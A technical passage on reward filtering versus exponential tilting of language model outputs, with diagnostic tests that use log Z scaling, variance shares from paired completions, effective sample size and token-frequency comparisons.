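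For independent tokens, log Z doubles when the length doubles, and −log P(r ≥ t) approaches a straight line. A reward can pass this test without being a literal sum. If log Z divided by the length tends to a smooth function of λ, the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, a generalisation of Cramér's theorem, gives the matching rate for the tail probability. The distance per token between the filtered and tilted outputs then tends to zero.

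If log Z grows in proportion to length but −log P(r ≥ t) levels off, the outputs probably follow different plans, and the filter mainly selects among those plans. If log Z stays flat, a fixed number of decisions probably determines the reward.

Many reward models score short and long outputs on the same scale. If the variance of the scores falls as 1/n, the score behaves like an average, and multiplying it by n gives a total that one can test as above. If the variance does not fall, the multiplied score behaves like the shared cause in the table, and the original score behaves like the first token.

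With 100,000 samples, the test can't measure events much rarer than one in 10,000. Weighting the samples by exp(λr) also reduces the effective sample size. For a normal reward r with standard deviation σ, it falls to about 100,000 × exp(−λ²σ²), which is about 1,800 when λσ = 2 and 12 when λσ = 3.

The variance shares can be estimated by having P complete each partial output just twice, independently. The correlation between the two final rewards equals the share of the reward's variance due to the first i tokens. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.01. If the correlation jumps from 0.05 to 0.6 within a few tokens, those tokens act as one large part, and the filter will come close to truncating their joint effect on the reward. If it rises steadily, no fixed position dominates.

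Finding decisive tokens whose positions vary between outputs also requires following individual outputs and estimating eᵢ at many points in each. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to predict the probability of success after each reasoning step from a limited number of sampled continuations. For a 0/1 reward, *PS-PPO* (2026) gives the remaining variance as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success given the text so far. It approximates an upper bound on this variance from the model's next-token probabilities, which takes less compute but is less direct. If most outputs have one or two very large changes, a tilt is not justified even when the shares are spread evenly across positions.

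Finally, one can compare the tokens in the filtered and tilted samples. The filtered sample consists of the outputs that pass, and the tilted sample consists of all the outputs, each weighted by exp(λr), with λ chosen so that the weighted average reward equals t. As with best-of-1,000, a filter that keeps one in 1,000 long outputs barely changes most tokens, so it is more useful to compare how each sample differs from P.

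If token frequencies shift from P by the same amount in the filtered and tilted samples, the tilt describes single tokens well. If they shift farther in the filtered sample by the same factor everywhere, the kept rewards are well above the threshold, and choosing λ to match their average should remove the difference. If the samples differ at only a few positions, those positions probably account for large shares of the variance. If neither sample differs measurably from P, their agreement isn't evidence for the theorem, because a parity reward would give the same result.
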